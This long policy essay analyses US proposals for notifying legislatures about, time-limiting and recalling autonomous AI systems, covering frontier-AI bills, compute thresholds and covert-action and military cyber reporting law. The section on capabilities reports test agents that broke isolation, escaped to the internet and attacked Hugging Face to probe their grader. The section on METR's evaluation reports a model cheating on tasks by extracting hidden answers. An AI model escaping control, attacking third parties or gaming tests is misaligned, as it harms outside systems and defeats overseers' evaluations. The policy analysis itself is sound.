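# Mandatory notification, time-limited authorisation and recall for highly capable autonomous AI systems

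## Notification, time limits and recall, and whom they bind

Mandatory notification, time-limited authorisation and recall are legal measures for controlling an activity that a legislature considers dangerous but does not want to ban. Notification obliges somebody to report the activity, time-limited authorisation puts an end date on the permission for it, and recall gives somebody the power to stop it once it is under way. Since 2023, lawyers, legislators and AI companies in the United States have proposed versions of these measures for highly capable autonomous AI systems, which take many steps and act on other systems without a person approving each act. Some proposals bind government agencies that use such systems, while others bind the companies that release them to customers or run them in-house.

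### What each device does

Notification is a legal duty to tell a named body about a deployment or an incident within a stated time. Authorisation is legal permission to deploy, which may come from a legislature, a minister or an agency. Expiry is the date that permission ends unless renewed. Recall means taking a system out of service, disabling it or restricting it after its release. Revocation ends the permission early, but the system may still be running afterwards.

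An intelligence agency might deploy an autonomous cyber agent that searches foreign networks for weaknesses and exploits them without asking an operator at each step. The agent runs on a frontier model, a general-purpose model at the leading edge of the field. The company that built the model also releases it to paying customers, who connect it to their own software.

Under a duty to notify, the agency has a few days to tell a legislative committee with access to secret material that the agent is in use. Members can question officials in closed session, object, or try to cut the programme's funding, but the agency has met its duty and can keep using the agent even if they all object. The company notifies a regulator and releases the model on the day it had planned.

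If the agency's permission lasts 180 days, it needs a new decision on day 181, and whoever makes that decision can review six months of logs and failures that nobody had at the start. But an expiry date doesn't help if the agent strays into a hospital's network on day 20. For the company, expiry would work like a licence renewal, but a lapse could also hurt thousands of businesses that depend on the model by then, a complication the agency seldom faces.

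Recall is needed on day 20. Someone with the authority orders the agent shut off, and its use ends. The order does not undo what the agent has done to the hospital or settle whether the agent may be used again. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machinery, also points out that many actors share control of an AI agent, so stopping it at one point can leave the activity going at another. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but not to copies on other people's machines.

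### The default rule

A time limit needs a default rule that sets what happens if nobody acts before the deadline. This rule often matters more than the number of days. Suppose a 180-day limit expires during a recess, before any vote has taken place. If the default is that the system stops, the agency must switch it off, and those who want to keep it must find a majority. If the default is that the system continues, its opponents must find the majority, and the expiry date becomes only a deadline for submitting a report.

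Even when a legal authorisation expires by default, its detailed provisions can let the activity continue. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American surveillance power that Congress has to renew, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after repeated deadlock. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that observers still expected the agencies to carry on under existing certifications until March 2027.

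Legislators can also set either a permission or a prohibition to lapse unless it is renewed. The War Powers Resolution limits a permission, since it requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 or 90 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, limit a prohibition. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a final order suspending a model would end after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. An earlier draft from the same sponsors applied a time-limited prohibition to the states. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would override state laws on how developers build models, and the override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

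Ninety days of official inaction can therefore shut a system down or allow it to restart, depending on whether a permission or a prohibition expires. A permission that expires suits a use that the law treats as exceptional, especially where the user holds most of the information and should have to return and explain itself. But a useful system, such as one defending a network, can be shut down because a committee fell behind schedule. A prohibition that expires protects a lawful business from being suspended indefinitely because of one official's mistaken forecast. However, the danger may outlast the order, and the official has to prove it again each time, perhaps with no new evidence.

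### The state and the company

The legislature's role depends on who deploys the system. When a government agency deploys the cyber agent, the executive branch is the user and ordinarily the supervisor too, and secrecy prevents the press and the public from providing outside scrutiny. A legislative committee with access to secret material may be the only outside body that learns of the agent, so the legislature has to oversee it directly. When a company releases the model, the executive is an outsider and can regulate it. The legislature then sets the conditions in a statute and oversees the agency that applies them. The company can also demand a hearing or go to court, which an intelligence service under orders from the president is unlikely to do.

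Rules for companies therefore tend to leave out the state's own systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act assign responsibility for commercial systems but exclude state actors. That is too broad for the AI Act, which binds public authorities in fields such as policing and migration. But the Act does exempt military, defence and national security uses, which matter most here. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The agency's cyber agent could therefore fall outside the bill while the company's release of the same model fell within it.

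In practice the two cases overlap. By June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, had supplied its Mythos 5 model to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government, and had released a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone, including the defenders, so the export controls had the effect of a recall.

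### What the systems can do

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says that today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own, whereas two years earlier the public knew AI mainly for looking things up and making pictures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using some 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the program that graded them worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

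In this test, the developer had asked for hacking and loosened the controls, so the result is better evidence of what the models can do than of how they behave when customers use them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so this was not an isolated case.

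In ordinary oversight, an inspector or a committee asks who approved the search, the strike or the payment, and what that person knew at the time. Nobody approved the 70,000 messages one by one, and the last human decision was to start the run. Malik and colleagues identify a legal problem with this in military settings, where a commander can disclaim knowledge of the particular acts because time passes between the authorisation and the attack. The system may also work too fast to produce any warning before the harm. Its reasons are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits of AI developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do. If no one can review the individual acts in time, the law can control only the decisions to start the system, keep it going and stop it.

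### From covert action to the bills of 2026

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former National Security Council lawyer, worked out a scheme for the first of those decisions in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). She modelled it on the American statute on covert action, which covers secret operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. The statute requires the president to find that an operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security, and to share the finding with congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before the operation begins.

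Deeks would apply a similar procedure to AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure would foreseeably do serious damage to the country's diplomatic or military relations. Her examples include tools that could start an armed conflict or use force autonomously, and tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. The president could not authorise such a tool without first signing an "AI Determination", which would have to:

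- describe the tool briefly;
- determine that its use is necessary to promote US national security;
- name the agency or agencies that may use it;
- assess that the use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
- conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The president would notify certain congressional committees within a short period of signing a determination (Deeks gives no number of days) and keep them informed afterwards, including about significant failures and significant changes in how an agency uses the tool. If Congress found a presidential signature too onerous, Cabinet-level officials could sign for their own agencies' tools and send the determinations to the committees that oversee those agencies. Deeks also allows for a longer or shorter list of covered tools, and for separate statutes for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

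An obvious objection is that the branch that wants the tool also weighs its risks. Deeks relies on the president's signature, which makes the president personally answerable, and on the drafting of the determination, which would probably involve lawyers and officials from several agencies, as it does for covert action. Her expectation is reasonable, but it concerns only the quality of the first decision. She cites the War Powers Resolution and its deadline as a precedent, yet her own scheme has no deadline. A determination would stay in force until a president withdrew it, and the committees would hear about failures but have no new power to end the tool's use.

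Some 2026 proposals apply to the state as deployer. Malik and colleagues want states to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation. In June, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would set guardrails for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. White House policy moved in the opposite direction that month, when President Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

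Most of the legislative effort has gone into rules for companies:

- The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reports and independent assessment with the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model. Its expiry dates fall on the government's orders, and a released model would need no renewal.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out, would make companies keep the means to shut their systems down, report covered incidents within 15 days, and obey shutdown orders from the Homeland Security Department.
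- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, which leaves nothing to renew or recall. Its sponsors' plans appear in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*
- Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government halt a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
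- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it the strongest of the current bills.

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute combines notification, expiry and recall for AI. Tam notes in *United States*, a late-November survey, that the federal proposals on audits, incident reports and shutdown have yet to become law. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. The annual defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the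 AI provisions lawmakers are trying to attach to it concern chip exports. State law has got as far as notification. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, but a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown is so far only a recommendation to its governor.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in seven. None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume. The US bills now pass to a Congress that Democrats will control from January. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, only its emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, and most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

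## Choosing which systems and which uses are covered

Whichever of these bills the new Congress takes up, its drafters have to decide which systems it covers before its deadlines or recall powers can apply to anyone. A law's trigger is the fact that brings a system under it. Triggers can be based on the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue and spending, what the model can do, how far it acts without a person, or what job someone gives it. All of them miss some dangerous systems, and developers and officials evade each in a different way.

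### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The developer knows the figure in advance, because it has to buy or rent the chips, and an inspector can check it against hardware records. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the usual arguments for and against such a threshold: compute is easier to observe than capability and rises with it, but better algorithms can produce large gains without a matching increase in compute, so some high-risk systems may fall below the threshold.

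A developer could try to stay under the threshold by building a model in stages. Suppose it trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Each stage is below the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act counts the original run and later substantial modifications together, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. However, when a small model is trained on a large one's outputs, nothing in the Act's definition adds the large model's compute to the small one's total. The definition also doesn't count computing power used after training, when a developer can often get better results from the same model by letting it work longer on a problem.

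Any fixed threshold goes out of date, so the power to change it matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The same clause requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains made smaller models dangerous, this requirement would call for a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set.

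The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require government testing of advanced models, also sets its threshold at 10^26. The Energy Secretary could propose any replacement definition, whether higher, lower or based on something other than compute, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law, which normally takes a vote of both houses and the president's signature. The advantage is that elected members would control who falls under the law. But the old threshold stays if Congress doesn't act, and it often doesn't. Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, told a conference in September that moving his AI bills through the House was "a frustratingly slow process", as Saxena reports. An agency with the power to raise or lower the threshold would keep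 it closer to the technology, and Congress could still overrule the agency by statute.

### Revenue and spending

Any company that trains a frontier model owes the FRONTIER Act's basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The Act then adds duties by size:

- A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for a yearly outside audit and report regularly on the risks of its internal use.
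- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending. It must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The totals cover the previous 36 months, so a company enters the lower tier if it averages about $17 million a year in revenue and about $333 million a year in development spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that not every developer should face the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Audits cost money, and a company's size can usually be determined from its accounts.

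The obvious ways for a company to evade the bill are to disguise development spending in its accounts or to split its business. The bill therefore counts development spending however the company books it, and includes affiliates. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company could exploit it.

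Requiring companies to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold leaves a larger gap. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $12 billion in three years on a model that it uses only in-house, earn $40 million from consulting, and belong to neither tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a risk plan, an audit or regular reports on its internal use. Letting high spending alone put a company in a tier would close the gap.

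### Catastrophic risk and the federal exclusion

The Act's emergency powers depend on harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give help, not available publicly, in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
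- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These figures exclude a lot of serious harm. If a model defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident.

The exclusion of lawful federal activity applies no matter how great the harm. Suppose the intelligence agency's cyber agent shuts down a foreign power grid on a lawful mission and 60 hospital patients die. The deaths exceed the Act's threshold, but the risk of them would not count as catastrophic. The Commerce Secretary could not suspend the model because of that risk, and the company's outside assessor would not have to consider it.

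The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity, and loss of control of a frontier model must be reported whether or not it creates a catastrophic risk. A company that learned that the agency's agent had escaped control would therefore still have to report it. But if the programme is secret, the company may never learn of the escape, and the executive's own lawyers normally decide whether the operation is lawful. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons can also delay its public report if it sends a copy to the Under Secretary. Commerce would then know about the supply, but no congressional committee would receive the report.

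Excluding some government use makes sense because few legislators want a Commerce official to halt a military operation. Government use therefore needs its own statute with its own trigger.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger covers systems that have the ability legislators are worried about. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would cover systems capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", WLRN reports. Developers cannot test in advance whether their models meet that description. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence in more detail, including long autonomous operation and the potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control. But it uses the definition to direct research and advice to Congress, and compute still determines who has to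 take part.

The time horizon looks more suitable for a statute because it is a single number. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on those tasks to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The result describes human working time, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as how long a system can run by itself.

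Suppose a statute required permission to release any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it packed code into its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how it scored such attempts.

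| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No permission needed |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Permission needed |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Permission needed |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If the statute did not mention cheating, OpenAI could cite the first row to show that its release was lawful, and a regulator could cite the others to show a violation. Writing METR's standard method into the law would settle the dispute, but it would also reward cheating, because the more often a model cheated, the lower its official capability would be. Yet breaking into a hidden test takes the sort of skill that a law on autonomous systems should cover.

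Another defect of the 40-hour threshold is that METR's tasks are not that long. In January METR (2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or longer. In March METR (2026) noted that none took more than 30 hours and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. A reduction of that size would turn a reading of 60 hours into 39, below the threshold. METR's public tracker marks all readings above 16 hours as unreliable. A reading of 40 hours would therefore be an extrapolation beyond the longest task the model had been tested on.

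The statute would also have to name the kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 24 minutes to an hour on such tasks.

A legal trigger would also change developers' incentives. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argued that a laboratory could raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on topics METR had made public, because only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood. A company facing a 40-hour trigger would instead want a lower score, and with so few long tasks, a handful of extra failures might be enough to stay below it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It says it changed no conclusions as a result,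 but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need a right of access that does not depend on the company's consent.

Lowering the trigger to eight hours would put all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol above it and keep the measurement in a range where METR has at least some tasks. But the trigger would soon cover every leading model, and a compute threshold could then do almost the same job more easily.

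A better arrangement would use compute to decide which models need testing, then have a named assessor weigh several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is capable enough to be covered. METR, for example, used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. Companies will contest such judgements, so the law would also have to give them a hearing.

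### Autonomy and type of use

Autonomy is an attractive trigger because it defeats ordinary oversight. Malik and colleagues would apply their notification duty to systems capable of starting cyber operations without a person approving each engagement in real time. Without the word "capable", an agency could avoid the duty by adding an approval button, having an officer press it several hundred times an hour, and claiming that a person was in charge. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" is meant to prevent the same evasion, but it leaves room to argue over what is meaningful.

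A definition based on autonomy alone would cover far too many systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Guidelines can reasonably be that broad, because an agent that books meeting rooms and one that attacks servers can carry the same kind of identification. But if an agency had to notify a legislative committee about both, the committee would soon stop reading the notices.

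Drafters can narrow the duty by type of use. Malik and colleagues limit theirs to offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, and exclude purely defensive tools to avoid discouraging states from defending themselves with AI. But an agent that traces an intruder to a server and disables the server is both defending a network and attacking a machine, and the agency decides whether to call the operation defensive or offensive. Drafters could avoid relying on that label by making the duty depend on the act, such as entering or altering a computer without its owner's consent.

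Deeks identifies high-risk tools mainly by their use, so model size does not matter. Her list would include a small program that selects people for detention, even if its training compute fell far below 10^26, but probably not a frontier model that summarises diplomatic cables.

Deeks's list fits government better than a compute threshold does, but an agency could work around parts of it. The agency could place an officer between the program's recommendation and the arrest, and deny that the tool leads "directly" to detention. Her test of serious damage to diplomatic or military relations requires forecasting how other states would react, and those who want the tool would make the forecast. She also suggests that Congress might prohibit high-risk uses that are intended or very likely to influence American politics or public opinion. The covert-action statute already has a similar ban.

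To decide which systems are covered, a law for agencies can begin with what the agency wants the system to do. This works less well for companies, because a developer may release one model to millions of customers and cannot know what each will do with it. A law for companies therefore has to begin with compute or size.

### Internal use, modified models and derived models

Both bills define deployment more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which a company also deploys a model by using it in its own offices. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless mainly for development or evaluation. The U.S. Senate bill requires access "outside the custody of the developer". A duty that starts with deployment in either sense does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself, even though OpenAI's agents attacked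 Hugging Face in July during an internal test.

The FRONTIER Act therefore names internal use separately. Large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, and the emergency powers would cover internal use too. But they would have to publish a report on a new model only when they deployed it. Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, is now reworking it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A company could do all of that work before anyone outside it used the resulting models.

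Emergency orders need to cover modified models explicitly, because otherwise a developer could avoid an order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. The FRONTIER Act extends these orders to versions that a developer produces by training the model further, compressing it or merging it with another. It also covers derived models, meaning models developed after the order and trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A derived model may have much of the original's ability without containing any of its files.

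These extensions apply only to emergency orders, and an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them. An unrelated rival that trained on the model's published answers would seem free to continue. For ordinary reporting, the Act relies on the term "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Retraining that makes the model much more capable but doesn't change how customers use it does not fit that definition well, unless the developer calls the result a new model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill more directly counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a covered developer.

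### When an official withholds the finding

A precise trigger can still fail if it depends on someone making a finding. Malik and colleagues identify this weakness in their own scheme. Their 72-hour duty applies to a system for which the state has established internally who holds command responsibility. An executive could avoid the committee by never establishing this, because the deadline would not start and the agency would have broken no rule.

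The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness in two places. First, the Commerce Secretary may issue a final emergency order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, or a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but is not obliged to make either. An outside assessor who sees such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider it. Second, the developer's own risk plan must describe how the developer decides whether a change is a substantial modification that requires disclosure. The Under Secretary would write criteria for that decision, but the developer would apply them first.

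A law can reasonably require an official to make a finding before suspending a lawful business, because the official should have to justify the order. A duty to notify has a different purpose, and Malik and colleagues conclude that authorising a qualifying deployment should trigger it. For the intelligence agency's cyber agent, a weak clause would require notice within 72 hours of the agency determining that the agent can act without human approval. A stronger clause would require notice within 72 hours of anyone authorising an offensive operation with an agent that has that ability. It is stronger because the agency can put off a determination indefinitely but cannot use the agent until somebody decides to start it.

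The signed determination in Deeks's scheme has a similar effect because the agency has no authority to use the tool without it, so delay hurts the people who want the tool.

Officials keep some discretion even then, because they can still claim that a tool doesn't qualify or that the agency is only running a pilot. Drafters can limit this discretion by counting the first use against a real target as an authorisation, whatever the agency calls it. They can also presume that an autonomous offensive tool qualifies unless a named official signs an exemption and sends it to the oversight committee.

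## Notifying a legislature when the state deploys the system

A notification law has to specify who in the legislature is told once an official authorises the intelligence agency's cyber agent, whether they are told before or after the agent starts work, what the notice must contain, and what happens if it is late or empty. American law already has rules on these points for secret operations, but they depend on who runs the operation. The CIA would have to report some uses of the agent before they began. The armed forces could report the same use two days afterwards or, in some cases, after the end of the quarter.

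| Existing duty | Who receives the notice | When | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action finding | Intelligence committees, or eight senior members | Before the operation, with exceptions | Intelligence collection and military operations |
| Sensitive military operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Most cyber operations |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Operations that the Pentagon rates as low-risk |
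| Use of a cyber weapon | Defence committees | Within 48 hours of the use | Intrusions that stop short of an attack |
| Quarterly cyber briefing | Defence committees | After the quarter ends | The individual deployment |

### Covert action

The strictest duty is in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The president's finding approving a covert action must be in writing, must name every agency that takes a significant part, and cannot approve an action that has already happened. In an emergency the president may decide without a written finding, but the decision must be recorded at the time and turned into a written finding within 48 hours.

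The president then reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the president can restrict the report to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both houses and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction, tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must open the finding to both committees or submit new reasons for keeping it restricted.

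The president can also give no advance notice. The law then requires a report "in a timely fashion", with an explanation, but sets no specific number of days.

An episode from 1986 shows how much a notice rule depends on good faith. The Congressional Research Service (2006) recounts that leaders of the Senate intelligence committee signed an agreement that year with William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence. Casey promised prior notice whenever a continuing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. President Reagan had reportedly signed a finding several months earlier that authorised a secret transfer of missiles to Iran. The congressional intelligence committees learned of the sales only after a Lebanese magazine exposed them in November. Congress rewrote the statute in 1991 and tightened the rules on findings, but did not define "timely"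 notice.

The cyber agent's operation counts as covert action only if it is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Disabling a foreign ministry's servers would qualify, but merely copying documents from them would not, because the statute excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Agencies must still keep the committees informed about intelligence activities in general, but collecting intelligence does not require a presidential finding each time.

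An autonomous agent can go from copying files to disabling servers in one session, without anyone making a new decision. The law requires written notice of a significant change to an approved covert action, but if the work began as intelligence collection, there is no approved covert action to change. A drafter can avoid this problem by requiring notice when an official authorises an agent that can disable servers, whatever its first task.

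### Military cyber operations

The armed forces run offensive cyber operations under separate law. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which puts them outside the covert-action rules. Reports on them go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses.

Malik and colleagues argue that these committees learn much less about a cyber operation than about a raid. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Secretary must notify the committees in writing within 48 hours when the armed forces try to kill or capture a specific person, act in self-defence or carry out a rescue. Congress required only prompt notice when it created this duty in 2013, and added the 48-hour deadline in 2016. The War Powers Resolution sets a similar deadline for sending forces into hostilities.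 For cyber operations, Malik and colleagues conclude from the quarterly briefing that a single aggregate report covers three months of offensive activity.

That conclusion is too strong, given two neighbouring provisions of the U.S. Code. One requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers offensive and defensive operations against a foreign terrorist organisation, or against a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. The operation must also be rated medium or high for at least one of several risks, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The other provision requires notice within 48 hours of using a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law.

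These provisions suit a human team better than an autonomous agent. The Pentagon normally rates the risks before the operation, when nobody knows which steps the agent will take. The 48-hour deadline for reporting a sensitive operation also runs from the operation itself. Unlike an overnight raid, an agent might stay in foreign networks for six months, and the Pentagon could argue that the 48 hours begin only when it leaves. The deadline for cyber weapons is clearer because it runs from their use, but an agent that spends those six months mapping a power grid may not yet count as a weapon in use. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to report whether a person approved the individual acts, so a committee could be notified on time without learning that an AI system had chosen the targets.

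### What a quarterly total leaves out

Congress learns of operations outside the 48-hour rules in the quarterly briefing. Under the U.S. Code, officials from the Pentagon's policy office, Cyber Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff brief the defence committees on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations of the previous quarter. They cover the operations command by command, explain legal issues and new presidential directives, and report on the readiness of the cyber forces. They also provide a short classified summary and an unclassified memorandum.

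Suppose Cyber Command authorises the agent on 5 January and the agent enters 400 foreign networks by the end of March. In the same quarter, the command's staff carry out 40 operations themselves. At a briefing on 15 April, officials might report 41 operations or 440, depending on whether they count authorisations or intrusions. Both totals would be accurate, but the members couldn't tell from either that 400 of the intrusions followed from one decision, or that no person had picked those networks. They would also be hearing about that decision 100 days after it was made.

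The officials could volunteer all this, since the statute calls for a description of the operations, not just a count. Members could also ask about it, if they knew enough to ask. But no provision requires a separate record for each deployment. In 2024, Congress also accepted less frequent briefings in a related field, when it replaced monthly counterterrorism briefings with quarterly ones that must also cover irregular warfare and other sensitive activities.

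### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last revised in 2023, is the main control on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. These reviews take place inside the department, and the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so the cyber agent would not get one. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. The act for 2025 requires reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but these are yearly, so they have the same weakness as a quarterly briefing and arrive later.

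The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, as part of his push for faster AI adoption. Six days later the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for a defence bill that would put the review process into statute.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's bill, which would require that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it off, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could help Congress a good deal if the committees can read it. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work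 under realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

The text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that contains something close to advance notice of a deployment. According to PolicyRisk's summary (2026), the Defense Secretary could approve a weapon that no person continuously monitors only after finding it safer than verified alternatives, notifying the defence committees and allowing 30 days for objections. A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would forbid autonomous lethal force unless the Secretary personally signed a waiver. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) describes a five-day unclassified notice of such waivers, with details in a classified annex.

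A 30-day wait is reasonable for a weapon that takes years to build and buy. It would work badly for a cyber agent that a small team can point at a new target in an afternoon, and the Coons-Reed bill exempts systems that are not weapons anyway. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* notes that the House's defence bill also requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, so negotiators have to reconcile the two versions. If the Senate's text is dropped, its supporters will have another chance soon because Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take over in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

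### A notice for each deployment

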